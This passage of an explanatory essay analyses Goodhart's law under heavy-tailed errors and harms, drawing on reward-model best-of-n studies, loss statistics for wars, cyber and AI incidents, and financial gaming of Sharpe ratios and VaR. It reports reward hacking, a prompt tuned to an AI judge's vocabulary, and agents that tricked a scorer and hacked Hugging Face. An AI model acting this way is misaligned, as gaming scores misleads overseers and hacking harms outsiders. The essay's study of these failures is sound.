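| **Incorrect answers have the higher mean** | accuracy falls, then rises towards 1 | accuracy falls towards 0 |

To estimate when a rise turns into a fall, Yano and colleagues use the fact that the largest of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Setting this equal for the two groups gives

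n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, n* is e⁸, or about 2,980. Doubling the gap in standard deviations to 0.5 reduces n* to about 7, and halving it to 0.125 raises n* to about 8 × 10¹³.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough crossover point, not the exact best n, although they report that it matched the best n well in their synthetic tests. The two can be far apart when n* is 2,980. Suppose half of the answers are correct, σc is 1 and σw is 1.25. Numerical calculation shows accuracy rising from 50% to a peak of about 74% near n = 30, which is about a hundredth of n*. Accuracy drops to 64% by n = 2,980 and returns to 50% only around n = 50,000.

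Yano and colleagues collected real scores by applying six reward models to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. In their summary of 18 combinations of reward model, problem set and language model, correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. About 71% of individual cases met both conditions for an eventual decline.

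That percentage probably overstates the danger. Variance reflects both tails, and in about two-thirds of the combinations the scores of incorrect answers were skewed to the left, so some of their extra variance comes from very low scores, which are never selected. Averaged over all problems, accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 attempts for each of the four reward models with full tables of results. With an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, accuracy rose from 33% at 32 attempts to 39% at 8,192. But on the problems where hacking occurred, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 16% to 5%.

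They also propose a stopping rule that doesn't require anyone to check answers. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stops sampling once the number of samples passes the estimated n*. With the Skywork model, the rule raised final accuracy on the hacking problems from 5% to 9% and used 28% fewer attempts across all problems, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

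The same analysis applies to heavy-tailed scores. Best-of-n can keep improving if the heavier tail belongs to the correct answers.

### Two scores with the same largest error

Even the size of the largest error doesn't determine how selection fails. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with only five possible outputs, so there are no tails and everything can be calculated exactly.

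| Output | Probability under the base policy | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both scores have a largest error of 0.9, but it occurs on the rarest output under score A and on the most common one under score B. The base policy has an average true value of 0.31. Under score A, best-of-n raises this to 0.68 at n = 8, but the average then falls to 0.29 at n = 100 and towards 0.10 as best-of-n picks output e more often. Under score B, best-of-n lowers the average from the start, to 0.18 at n = 2 and below 0.01 at n = 8.

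Score B does more damage, but its flaw is easier to find because it affects half the outputs. Score A makes its largest error on one output in 200, so someone who checked a few dozen outputs would probably miss that error and see that selection was working well.

Distance from the base policy does not reliably predict damage either. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the score overrates by 1, so the average error under the base policy is 0.33. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.28 nats from the base policy can lower the average error to 0.15 because it chooses the overrated output less often. Another policy raises the error to 0.40 with a divergence of only 0.013 nats.

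A limit on KL divergence still gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on independence. If all errors lie within an interval of width M, then, as Wahi derives from a standard inequality, a new policy can raise the average error by at most

M × √(KL / 2)

The errors of score A run from −0.1 to 0.9, so M is 1 and a policy within 0.02 nats of the base can add at most 0.1. The guarantee is useful only if M is small. If errors reach the thousands or millions, it doesn't rule out the low-KL policies described earlier.

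Wahi also cites a production system in which the optimiser revised a prompt instead of a model. The new prompt used the preferred vocabulary of the AI judge that scored the answers. The pass rate for the answers' stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

### Whether independence is a useful assumption

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* praised its use of mathematics but found it implausible that the error would be independent of the true value. The reviewer argued that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a measure behaves differently in different domains, and that this kind of error is nothing like random noise. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. Similarly, an expert who normally judges research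 proposals well might misjudge one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

Thomas and Kwa already conceded in the post that V and X won't be independent. They expect more complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate, so both V and X vary more. Some very good plans may instead be easier to evaluate, as when a computer can check a formal proof. Their advice therefore allows someone to rely on an evaluator with heavy-tailed errors if they have a reason to think the dependence works in their favour. In the later paper, Kwa and colleagues warn that the obvious ways of weakening the independence assumption make the theorems false.

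The dependence that Thomas and Kwa describe could be helpful. Suppose each plan has its own scale S, and V and X are each S times a separate, independent standard normal variable. Given S, the expected value is half the score. Since that is true for every S, it is true overall, even if S varies so much that V and X both have heavy tails. The dependence becomes a problem when errors grow faster than stakes.

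The reviewer's kind of dependence is much more dangerous. Suppose the simulator again makes wild errors on one rule in 1,000, but those rules also lose 30 life-years per 1,000 patients on average. Their scores are still centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Among 10,000 rules, one of them has the highest score about 95% of the time, and the hospital's choice has an average true value of about −28, compared with −0.03 for a random rule. This can happen even if all of these distributions are normal.

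Some predictions are still possible without independence. The theorems about how far a policy can raise its score under a KL penalty don't assume it, and neither do the bounds on average error. The theorem on catastrophic Goodhart can also be adapted. Suppose candidates fall into a few groups, error is independent of true value within each group, and one group has by far the heaviest error tail. Hard selection then leads to the average true value of that group instead of the average for all candidates. To predict the result, the hospital would need to know which rules its simulator models worst and how good those rules are with real patients.

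## What heavy-tailed harm changes, with or without optimisation

Suppose the hospital has finished choosing and now uses rule 87 every day. The loss L still varies from one adverse event to the next. A heavy tail in L affects how much money the hospital should set aside, how far it can trust its own accident records and whether insurance will help.

### How few events carry the total

Let L follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent a above 1. The worst fraction p of events starts at p^(−1/a) times the minimum loss, and losses beyond any level average a/(a − 1) times that level. Multiplying the two and dividing by the overall mean gives the share of all harm that the worst fraction p causes:

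p^(1 − 1/a)

With a = 1.2, the worst 1% of events cause 46% of all harm, and the worst one in 10,000 cause 22%. If severities are exponential, the worst fraction p of events causes a share p(1 − ln p) of all harm, which is about 6% for the worst 1% and 0.1% for the worst one in 10,000.

A heavy tail doesn't guarantee this much concentration. For a Pareto distribution with a = 3, the worst 1% cause slightly less than 5% of the harm, which is less than under an exponential distribution. Harm can be more concentrated under a lognormal than under either of these, even though a lognormal's mean and variance are finite. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fits a lognormal to cyber losses, with a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million. The mean is higher than 90% of the losses, and under this fit the worst 1% cause about 80% of the total.

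### Why the average of past losses is usually too low

With a = 1.2 again and a minimum loss of $1 million, the true mean is $6 million, but half of all records of 100 events contain nothing above $63 million. Records whose worst loss is exactly $63 million average only about $4 million. The missing third comes from events that are too rare to appear in most records but large enough to raise the mean substantially. The few records that do contain such an event have averages above the true mean, sometimes enormously so.

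When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the chance that a long record has an average below the true mean approaches 1/a, which is five in six for a = 1.2. The typical shortfall shrinks only as n^(1/a − 1), or n^(−1/6), where n is the number of events. It takes roughly 130,000 events to reduce the shortfall to 10% of the true mean. With exponential severities, 100 events are enough for a standard error of 10%.

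When the mean is infinite (a of 1 or less), the average loss tends to keep growing as the record gets longer. For a below 1, the total loss in a long record is on average 1/(1 − a) times the largest single loss. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) applies this relation to nuclear accidents, where a 60% share of the total for the largest accident corresponds to a = 0.4.

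### When pooling stops helping

Suppose 100 hospitals, each facing one independent loss, agree to split the total equally. A hospital's bill is very large mainly when a single loss somewhere in the pool is about 100 times as large, by the principle of one big jump. For a power law and a level x far above the typical loss,

P(average of n losses > x) ≈ n × P(L > nx) ≈ n^(1 − a) × P(L > x)

With a = 3, pooling makes a very large bill 10,000 times less likely. With a = 1.2, it cuts the chance by only 60%, and with a = 1 it makes no difference. With a = 0.7, pooling makes such a bill about four times as likely, because each hospital now also pays a hundredth of the bill for any disaster at the other 99, and a hundredth of the worst bills is still ruinous.

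Insurers avoid this by capping what they pay. Capped losses have finite variance, so a large enough pool works again, but the hospital bears everything above the cap.

Exponents this low do occur. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites estimates for banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, in eight lines of business. The estimates range from 0.7 to 1.2, and six are below 1, although only two are significantly so.

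### Wars, nuclear accidents and cyber losses

Wars have one of the longest records. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives a power-law fit that *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) had tested. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) analyses the costs of nuclear accidents. For cyber losses, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studies events that hit several organisations at once, and *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) uses damage recorded by the French Gendarmerie.

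| Losses | Unit | Sample | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | battle deaths | 95 wars, 51 of them in the fitted tail | 0.53 |
| Nuclear accidents | cost | 125 accidents above $10 million | about 0.65 |
| Cyber events with several victims, 2020–2024 | number of victims | over 150 events | 0.74 |
| Cyber damage, French Gendarmerie | money | about 61,000 amounts | 1.24 |

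The first three exponents imply an infinite mean if the power law continues for ever.

The median interstate war killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. According to Clauset and colleagues, the 38 interstate wars since 1946 averaged about 93,000 battle deaths. The Second World War alone adds 175,000 deaths per war to the average for all 95 wars since 1823, so the postwar average would be far too low for the longer period.

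Clauset and colleagues also suggest that the tail comes from repeated multiplication, which produces a few enormous totals. The amount of fighting in one year tends to be a multiple of the amount in the year before, and a tenfold or even hundredfold rise is about as likely as an equally large fall. Very large civil wars are an exception because their fighting tends to subside, and they have fewer extreme death tolls.

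The nuclear exponent is much less certain. It is 0.49, 0.76 or 0.57 depending on whether it is estimated from the 64, 31 or 13 costliest accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) compares a Pareto tail with a = 0.55 to a version that becomes heavier, with a = 0.4, above $1.1 billion. The estimated yearly chance of an accident more damaging than Fukushima is 0.54% under the first model and 0.88% under the second. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds similar power-law tails in five successive groups of 25 nuclear incidents. Engineers' safety analysis had predicted a tail light enough for both the mean and the variance to be finite, so it underestimated the chance of the worst losses.

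Henderson and colleagues used a language model to find linked claims in insurance records. They counted victims because the claims did not give total economic losses. In their fit, an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. (Their printed formula has 10^(−1.74) where it should have 10^(−0.74), but the result is right.) They set the largest event, the MOVEit data theft, at $2 billion and estimate that a $200 billion event would occur about once in 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years across resampled data.

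They find this reassuring, since natural disasters have caused losses of that size more often. But their figures imply that events at least as large as MOVEit, counted at $2 billion each, have an expected cost of about $0.5 billion a year. The expected cost is about $1 billion for events a hundred times larger and over $2 billion for events a thousand times larger. When a is below 1, most of the expected cost comes from events larger than any seen so far.

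### Power law or lognormal?

A wide lognormal can look like a power law over several orders of magnitude, so many of these fits are disputed. Henderson and colleagues found that the lognormal fit slightly better on average, but not significantly. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022) selects the lognormal over the Pareto and Weibull distributions for all three types of cyber loss it fits. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), tests could not reject a lognormal or a generalised Pareto for any event type but one. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018) finds that a lognormal fits best overall but that a power law could describe the largest conflicts.

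The argument has been sharpest over epidemics. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) cites his work with Pasquale Cirillo as showing that pandemic deaths have a tail exponent clearly below 1, and concludes that nobody should base decisions on their average. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyses the same data and calls the result inconclusive. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) fits a power law with a = 0.34 to the 43 deadliest epidemics and a lognormal to all 72.

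Extrapolating the power law gives a chance of about 1.7% that an epidemic in this class kills over a billion people, while extrapolating the lognormal gives about 0.25%. The lognormal also has a finite mean of about 26 million deaths, but more than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill over 8 billion people. Whichever fit is used, decisions about the worst cases still need a judgement about what limits an epidemic.

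### What is known about losses from AI

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a fit of a severity distribution to records of AI incidents. The nearest work, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates 1,498 incidents from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5. The ratings rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so the ten worst could account for a twentieth of the financial harm or nearly all of it.

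The paper's concentration indices don't fill this gap, because they measure how incidents cluster across the rating levels. Of the ten kinds of harm, environmental harm has the lowest severity ratings but is the most concentrated, because almost every incident has the same low rating. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not mean greater severity.

Modellers lack loss data for AI, so they borrow from other fields. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds too few AI catastrophes to estimate how often extreme losses coincide, and proposes using cloud outages and similar events instead. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses cyber and software losses to check that its range of severities is plausible, but does not use them to estimate claim rates for AI agents. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025)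 models a warehouse robot as an example, starting from data on conventional machines and adding a small chance of a heavy-tailed failure. Experts judge how large that chance is and how heavy the tail should be.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody controls the worst risks. The paper's rough index of incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, but the worst incidents seem to be getting worse. A notable case in 2022 was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated statements that it claimed had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

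These cases show that individual losses can now be larger, but they don't show that the tail is heavier. If AI systems take on more valuable work, every loss may grow by the same factor, which raises the worst loss without changing the tail exponent. The number of incidents in the same index also roughly quadrupled over those two years, and with a = 1.2 that alone would make the largest loss about three times as large. Trout and colleagues have a stronger reason for concern about pooling, because three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. One fault could therefore cause losses for many policyholders at once, whereas the calculation for the 100 hospitals assumed independent losses.

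Experts give high probabilities of disaster from AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds about 24 risks. They counted an outcome as a catastrophe if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments take no additional measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. The highest average estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% assuming pragmatic precautions.

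Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. We also can't infer a tail exponent from them, because the top category is open-ended and groups a loss of $200 billion with one of $20 trillion. Someone who expects a catastrophe might believe that losses follow a light-tailed distribution with a very large scale.

The third kind of evidence is a theoretical model. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system with some feature, such as its computing resources, that fluctuates at random. The loss is zero while this feature stays below a threshold, but beyond the threshold the system jumps to a new state and causes damage. Perrier concludes that losses in this model have a tail like a Pareto distribution's.

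That depends on how the loss behaves just past the threshold. If the loss is (c − c*)^(−k), it is largest right at the threshold. A loss above y then requires c to land within y^(−1/k) of the threshold, and the probability of that is roughly proportional to y^(−1/k). The loss therefore has a power-law tail with a = 1/k, even if c is normally distributed. But if the loss grows with distance, as (c − c*)^k, it has a power-law tail only if c has one. Perrier's theorem mixes the two cases, because it assumes that the distance needed for a large loss shrinks to zero but gives a formula in which that distance grows. The paper's main example belongs to the second case. No measurements show which case, if either, describes real AI systems.

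### Choosing on a score unrelated to harm

Now let the hospital choose among its 10,000 rules again. Suppose that the harm a rule would cause, in both the number and the size of events, is independent of the scores. Let L_j be the total loss in a year under rule j, and let J be the rule that the hospital chooses by looking at the scores. Then

P(L_J > x) = Σ P(J = j) × P(L_j > x | J = j) = Σ P(J = j) × P(L_j > x)

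where the sum runs over all the rules. The second step works because J = j is a fact about scores, which carry no information about harm. All the rules come from the same base distribution, so P(L_j > x) is the same for each of them before the hospital learns anything about their harm. The whole expression therefore equals the probability for a rule picked at random.

Choosing a higher score thus leaves the whole distribution of harm unchanged, including expected harm. This holds for best-of-n, thresholds and training that depends only on the score. It requires no assumption about tails, so it applies even when expected harm is infinite. It fails if harm rises with the score, as it might if reckless rules also look the most efficient.

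Heavy-tailed harm can be ruinous even when the score is perfect. Suppose the simulator makes no errors and the hospital adopts the best rule. The rule brings benefits worth $100 million a year and causes ten adverse events a year, with the Pareto losses described earlier. Expected harm is $60 million a year, so the rule yields an average net benefit of $40 million a year. If the hospital has $200 million in reserves, it still faces a 41% chance that the loss from at least one event in the next thirty years will exceed them. With exponential losses of the same mean, the chance would be about one in a trillion.

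Conversely, Goodhart's law can make optimisation a waste of effort without causing a disaster. Suppose the hospital tests 10,000 wordings for its appointment reminders and keeps the one with the most clicks. Automated email scanners also click on links, which adds a heavy-tailed error unrelated to how useful a wording is. The winner is then hardly better than a wording picked at random. Patients receive an ordinary reminder, and the hospital has wasted 10,000 tests.

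### When expected harm is infinite

If severities have an exponent of 1 or less and no upper limit, every rule has infinite expected harm, so none has a finite true value. A rule that causes half as many accidents as another, with the same distribution of sizes, is clearly safer, but comparing expected harm can't show this because both figures are infinite. The hospital could instead compare how likely each rule is to cause a loss too large for the hospital to survive.

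Real losses have limits, so the distribution can be cut off at the largest possible loss, but the choice of cut-off then largely determines the mean. Under the power-law fit for wars, a war in the fitted tail causes 570,000 battle deaths on average if no war can be deadlier than the Second World War. If the limit is 8 billion deaths, the average is 10.5 million. We can't determine the right limit from the record of past wars.

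The economist Martin Weitzman showed another way expected harm can be infinite in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). In a simplified version of his argument, future consumption is e^(−D) times today's, where D measures the decline, and the harm from having little to consume is proportional to 1 divided by consumption, and so to e^D. If D is normal with a known variance, the average of e^D is finite. But people have to estimate the variance from limited data, and averaging over its possible values can turn the normal distribution into a Student's t. The average of e^D is then infinite, as it is for any heavy-tailed D.

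Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it would justify giving up almost all present consumption to secure a little in the future. He avoided that conclusion by setting a floor below which consumption could not fall, but he argued that the results of a cost–benefit analysis could then depend heavily on where the floor was set.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail must be heavy, and welfare must also fall fast enough as consumption approaches zero. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, expected harm is finite however heavy the tail is.

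Nordhaus's objection removes the infinity, but we still have to choose the limit. Suppose the chance of a decline greater than D is (0.1/D)³ for large D, and measure harm so that today's consumption counts as 1. The cases that reach the floor then add 0.001 to expected harm if the floor is one hundredth of today's consumption, 0.38 if it is one millionth, and 16 if it is one hundred-millionth. We could not determine which floor to use from data on ordinary declines in consumption.

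## How harm left out of a score becomes error in it

Suppose the hospital's simulator counts the life-years that patients gain from faster treatment but leaves out the life-years they lose when a rule goes wrong. Let B be a rule's benefit in a year and L its total loss in the same year. The score is B and the true value is B − L, so the error is

X = U − V = B − (B − L) = L

The error X therefore has the same tail as the harm L. If L has a tail exponent of 1.2, so does X, even if the benefits are normally distributed and a plot of the 10,000 scores looks unremarkable. Kwa and colleagues considered this cancellation unusual, but it happens whenever someone measures light-tailed benefits and ignores heavy-tailed harms.

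In this formula, V is the outcome of a single year. If V is a long-run average instead, X is the rule's *expected* yearly loss, and the tail of X depends on how much that expected loss varies between rules. If all 10,000 rules had the same heavy-tailed distribution of accident losses, the error would be the same for every rule and the ranking would be correct.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the same link when discussing algorithms that change their surroundings. Developers often test an algorithm on fixed data, such as records of past users. Once people start using the algorithm, it may change their habits, so it can perform very differently from its test score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the test score might have no long right tail even though the goal and the error both have long tails, in which case the right tail of the error would essentially be the left tail of the goal. They infer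 that the damage from optimising the score might depend mostly on which side of the goal's distribution has the thicker tail. They call this "somewhat speculative" because the goal and the error are probably not independent, so their theorems don't apply.

They are right about the link between the tails, but the inference about damage doesn't follow. Suppose B is standard normal and L is an independent Pareto loss with exponent 1.2 and mean 0.6. The left tail of V is far thicker than its right tail, and V and X meet every condition for catastrophic Goodhart except independence. Yet choosing on a score unrelated to harm leaves expected harm unchanged, as shown earlier, so

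E[V | B ≥ t] = E[B | B ≥ t] − E[L]

A rule picked at random has an expected value of −0.6, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 rules has one of about 3.25. If V and X had the same distributions but were independent, expected value would eventually fall back to −0.6. Here, a large loss raises the error and lowers the true value by the same amount, so it doesn't help a rule score highly.

### When harm rises with the score

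Suppose that rules with higher scores tend to cause more harm. Let h(b) be the expected harm among rules that score b. Their expected true value is b − h(b), which rises with the score only while h(b) rises by less than one unit per unit of score.

For example, a rule might save time by shortening the first assessment of each patient. A small cut does little harm, but a large one makes staff miss cases of sepsis. If h(b) = b²/20, expected value is b − b²/20. It peaks at 5 when b = 10, returns to zero at b = 20 and is negative beyond that.

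If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 2, best-of-n gives these averages:

| Number of rules, n | Score of the winner | Harm | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 19.6 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 24.2 | 29.6 | −5.4 |

The hospital would do best to stop at about 80 rules. With 10,000, it would do worse than by picking a rule at random.

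This decline can happen even when the error has a light tail, as it would if scores were normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 3 and each rule's harm were exactly b²/20. A random rule would then have an average value of 4.55, while the highest-scoring of 10,000 would average about −1.7.

These averages also don't depend on how the harm is spread over time. The table would be the same whether a rule lost b²/20 every year or 50b² in one year out of 1,000, but the hospital would notice the yearly loss much sooner.

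METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) describe how OpenAI agents worked for days to trick a scorer and hacked the company Hugging Face. A score for completing tasks can leave out this kind of damage to outsiders.

### How a rare loss stays out of the record

Suppose a trading strategy earns 1 in every period but also has a 0.001 chance of losing 2,000 in each one. On average it loses 1 per period. But the chance of no large loss in 250 periods, about a year of trading days, is 0.999^250, or 78%. Most one-year records would therefore show a gain of exactly 1 in every period.

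It takes about 3,000 periods, or 12 years, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one loss. Showing that the strategy loses money takes longer. The strategy would break even if the chance of a loss were 0.0005, and it takes about 16,000 periods, or 64 years, for the difference between that and the actual chance of 0.001 to reach two standard errors. Lo (2001) makes a similar calculation in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* for an event with a 5% chance each year. Estimating that chance with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data.

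Choosing by past results makes the problem worse. Suppose an investor compares a safe strategy that earns 0.5 per period with ten independent copies of the bad one, and picks the one with the best one-year record. The investor picks the safe strategy only if all ten copies have had a loss, and the probability of that is less than one in a million. So the investor almost always picks a strategy whose record overstates its true average by 2 per period.

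Databases can also omit losses. Lo points out that few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of funds that have closed. If each bad strategy closed after its first loss and was dropped from the database, every remaining record would be perfect.

A loss that is always 2,000 doesn't have a heavy tail, but the worst heavy-tailed losses are missing from most records in the same way, as in the earlier example with records of 100 events.

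### Selling insurance against a crash

Investors can easily build something close to this strategy with options. A put option on a share index pays its owner if the index ends up below an agreed level, called the strike. The seller receives a payment at the start and usually keeps it all, but can lose a great deal in a crash.

Lo illustrates this with an invented hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners. Starting with $10 million, the fund sells puts on the S&P 500 with strikes about 7% below the current level. Lo applied the strategy to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999:

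| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |

The Sharpe ratio, a standard score for investments, divides the average return above a safe interest rate by the standard deviation of returns. The fund's ratio was about twice the index's, although running the fund required no skill at picking shares.

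The only warning came in August and September 1998, when the fund lost 18.3% and then 16.2%. It then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November and ended the year up 87.3%, so an investor could easily have taken the episode as evidence of resilience.

The fund's first trade shows how much risk it was taking. In December 1991, with the index at 387, it sold 2,300 contracts with a strike of 360 and collected about $1.1 million. Each contract covered 100 units of the index. If the index had fallen by 20% by the time the options expired in March, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million. Its net loss of $10.5 million would have been more than its starting capital.

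Inspecting the fund's holdings might not reveal the risk either. Lo describes a second invented fund that holds 500 shares and no options. It buys more of a share as the price falls and sells as the price rises, in amounts that reproduce the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put. To an outsider, these trades look like ordinary bargain-hunting.

Lo's example doesn't prove that selling puts loses money on average. As he notes, reinsurers sell protection against catastrophes as a business, but they know how large the losses can be and set aside capital for them. An investor can't tell from eight years without a severe crash whether the payments were large enough to compensate for the risk.

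Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, calculated how high a manager with no skill can push the Sharpe ratio. In one example, the index has an expected return of 15% a year, a volatility of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. The best portfolio that combines the index with two options reaches 0.743, and the theoretical maximum is 0.748.

For each unit of the index, the two-option portfolio sells 2.58 puts with strikes 12% below the current level and 0.77 calls with strikes 12% above it. The calls pay their owners if the index rises above the strike. Selling them gives up part of the largest gains, which improves the Sharpe ratio because the standard deviation counts unusually good years as risk. Selling puts brings in steady income in exchange for larger losses in a crash. If the index fell by 30% in a year, this portfolio would lose about 75% of its value.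 With the lognormal returns in the example, a fall that large would happen about once in 2,000 years. Lo points out that real financial returns have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

The improvement from 0.631 to 0.748 is modest, but these are long-run values that include the crashes. Goetzmann and colleagues expect the distortion to be larger in short records, where a crash may not have happened yet. They cite a possible example from the Wall Street Journal, Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed to have the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. Its success seems to have come partly from selling puts. The Art Institute of Chicago invested in the fund and lost nearly $43 million.

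Better scoring formulas help only partly. Ingersoll and Welch (2007) show in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* that managers can game popular measures even when trading is expensive. They also identify conditions under which there is a measure that managers can't manipulate. This measure resembles a power utility function averaged over a fund's past returns, and it can give large losses extra weight. But no formula that uses only past returns can penalise a loss that hasn't happened. In the 250-period example, a bad strategy with no losses so far would get the same score as a strategy that always earns 1.

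Changing how managers are paid doesn't fully solve the problem either. According to *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, managers without skill can collect a substantial part of the fees meant for skilled ones under any scheme that rewards superior performance, even if investors delay payment, claw back bonuses or impose penalties. If investors held back a bonus for 250 periods in the earlier example, the manager would still have a 78% chance of keeping it.

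### A limit that ignores the size of the loss

Financial firms often limit risk with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss they expect to exceed only with some small probability. A 1% limit of $10 million means the chance of losing more than $10 million can be at most 1%. A firm with a 5% chance of losing $12 million would break this limit, but one with a 0.9% chance of losing $200 million would meet it, even though its expected loss from these losses is three times as high.

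Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), model an investor who does as well as possible under such a limit. The investor pays for protection against moderate losses but leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, because protection against them costs the most and the limit treats a large loss the same as a ruinous one. Paying for the protection leaves the investor with less money in the worst outcomes than an investor with no limit would have.

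The investor may even hold more shares than an unrestricted investor when a fall in the market brings the portfolio close to the limit. If the market recovers, the larger holding may bring the portfolio back to the required level. If the market keeps falling, the losses are larger, but the limit doesn't penalise them.

Basak and Shapiro compare a VaR limit with a limit on expected loss, which accounts for both the likelihood and the size of losses. In many of their numerical examples, losses in the worst outcomes are two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the expected-loss limit. Most of that gap arises because the expected-loss limit reduces the worst losses. The VaR limit makes them only 1% to 10% larger than they would be with no limit.

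Their model also assumes that prices move without sudden jumps. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds jumps and finds that they push the investor towards insuring against all losses below the required level, which reduces the problem. It also finds that an investor who ignores or underestimates the risk of jumps exceeds the VaR limit.

### Including more of the harm

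The most direct remedy is to include the missing harm in the score. If the simulator records a fraction c of the harm, the score is B − cL and the error is (1 − c)L. The error is smaller, but its tail exponent is the same unless c = 1.

Measuring only part of the harm can still help a great deal, depending on how much is left out. In the b²/20 example, suppose the simulator subtracts half of the harm. The score is then b − b²/40, which is highest at b = 20, where the true value is zero. If it subtracts 80% of the harm, the score is highest at b = 12.5, where the true value is 4.7, close to the best possible value of 5.

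Subtracting expected harm doesn't distinguish between frequent small losses and rare enormous ones with the same mean. The hospital could give the enormous ones extra weight by using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which at the 1% level is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The strategy with the rare loss of 2,000 gains 1 in more than 99% of periods, so its 1% value-at-risk shows no loss, but its 1% CVaR is a loss of 199 per period.

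Suppose the hospital subtracts a hundredth of the 1% CVaR from a rule's expected value. If a rule that scores b loses exactly b²/20 every year, the best score falls only from 10 to 9.9. If the rule instead loses 5b² in one year out of 100, its expected harm is the same, but its CVaR is 100 times as large, and the best score falls to 5. This caution lowers the chosen rule's expected value from 5 to 3.75.

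Basak and Shapiro's results support limiting the size of losses as well as their probability, but they did not test CVaR. Their expected-loss limit applies to losses that take wealth below a fixed level, while CVaR is the average loss in the worst cases, which make up a fixed fraction of the total. They also assume the investor knows the probability of every outcome.

That assumption matters because CVaR is no better than the data used to calculate it. In 78% of the one-year records described earlier, the estimated CVaR would be a gain of 1, not a loss of 199. If the losses have a tail exponent of 1 or less and no upper limit, the CVaR is infinite at every level, like the mean. If the simulator leaves out a kind of harm completely, the CVaR of its output won't include that harm.

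### Limiting selection with a quantilizer

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits unmeasured harm without requiring anyone to know what causes it. It ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, the hospital would pick at random from its 100 highest-scoring rules instead of adopting the top one.

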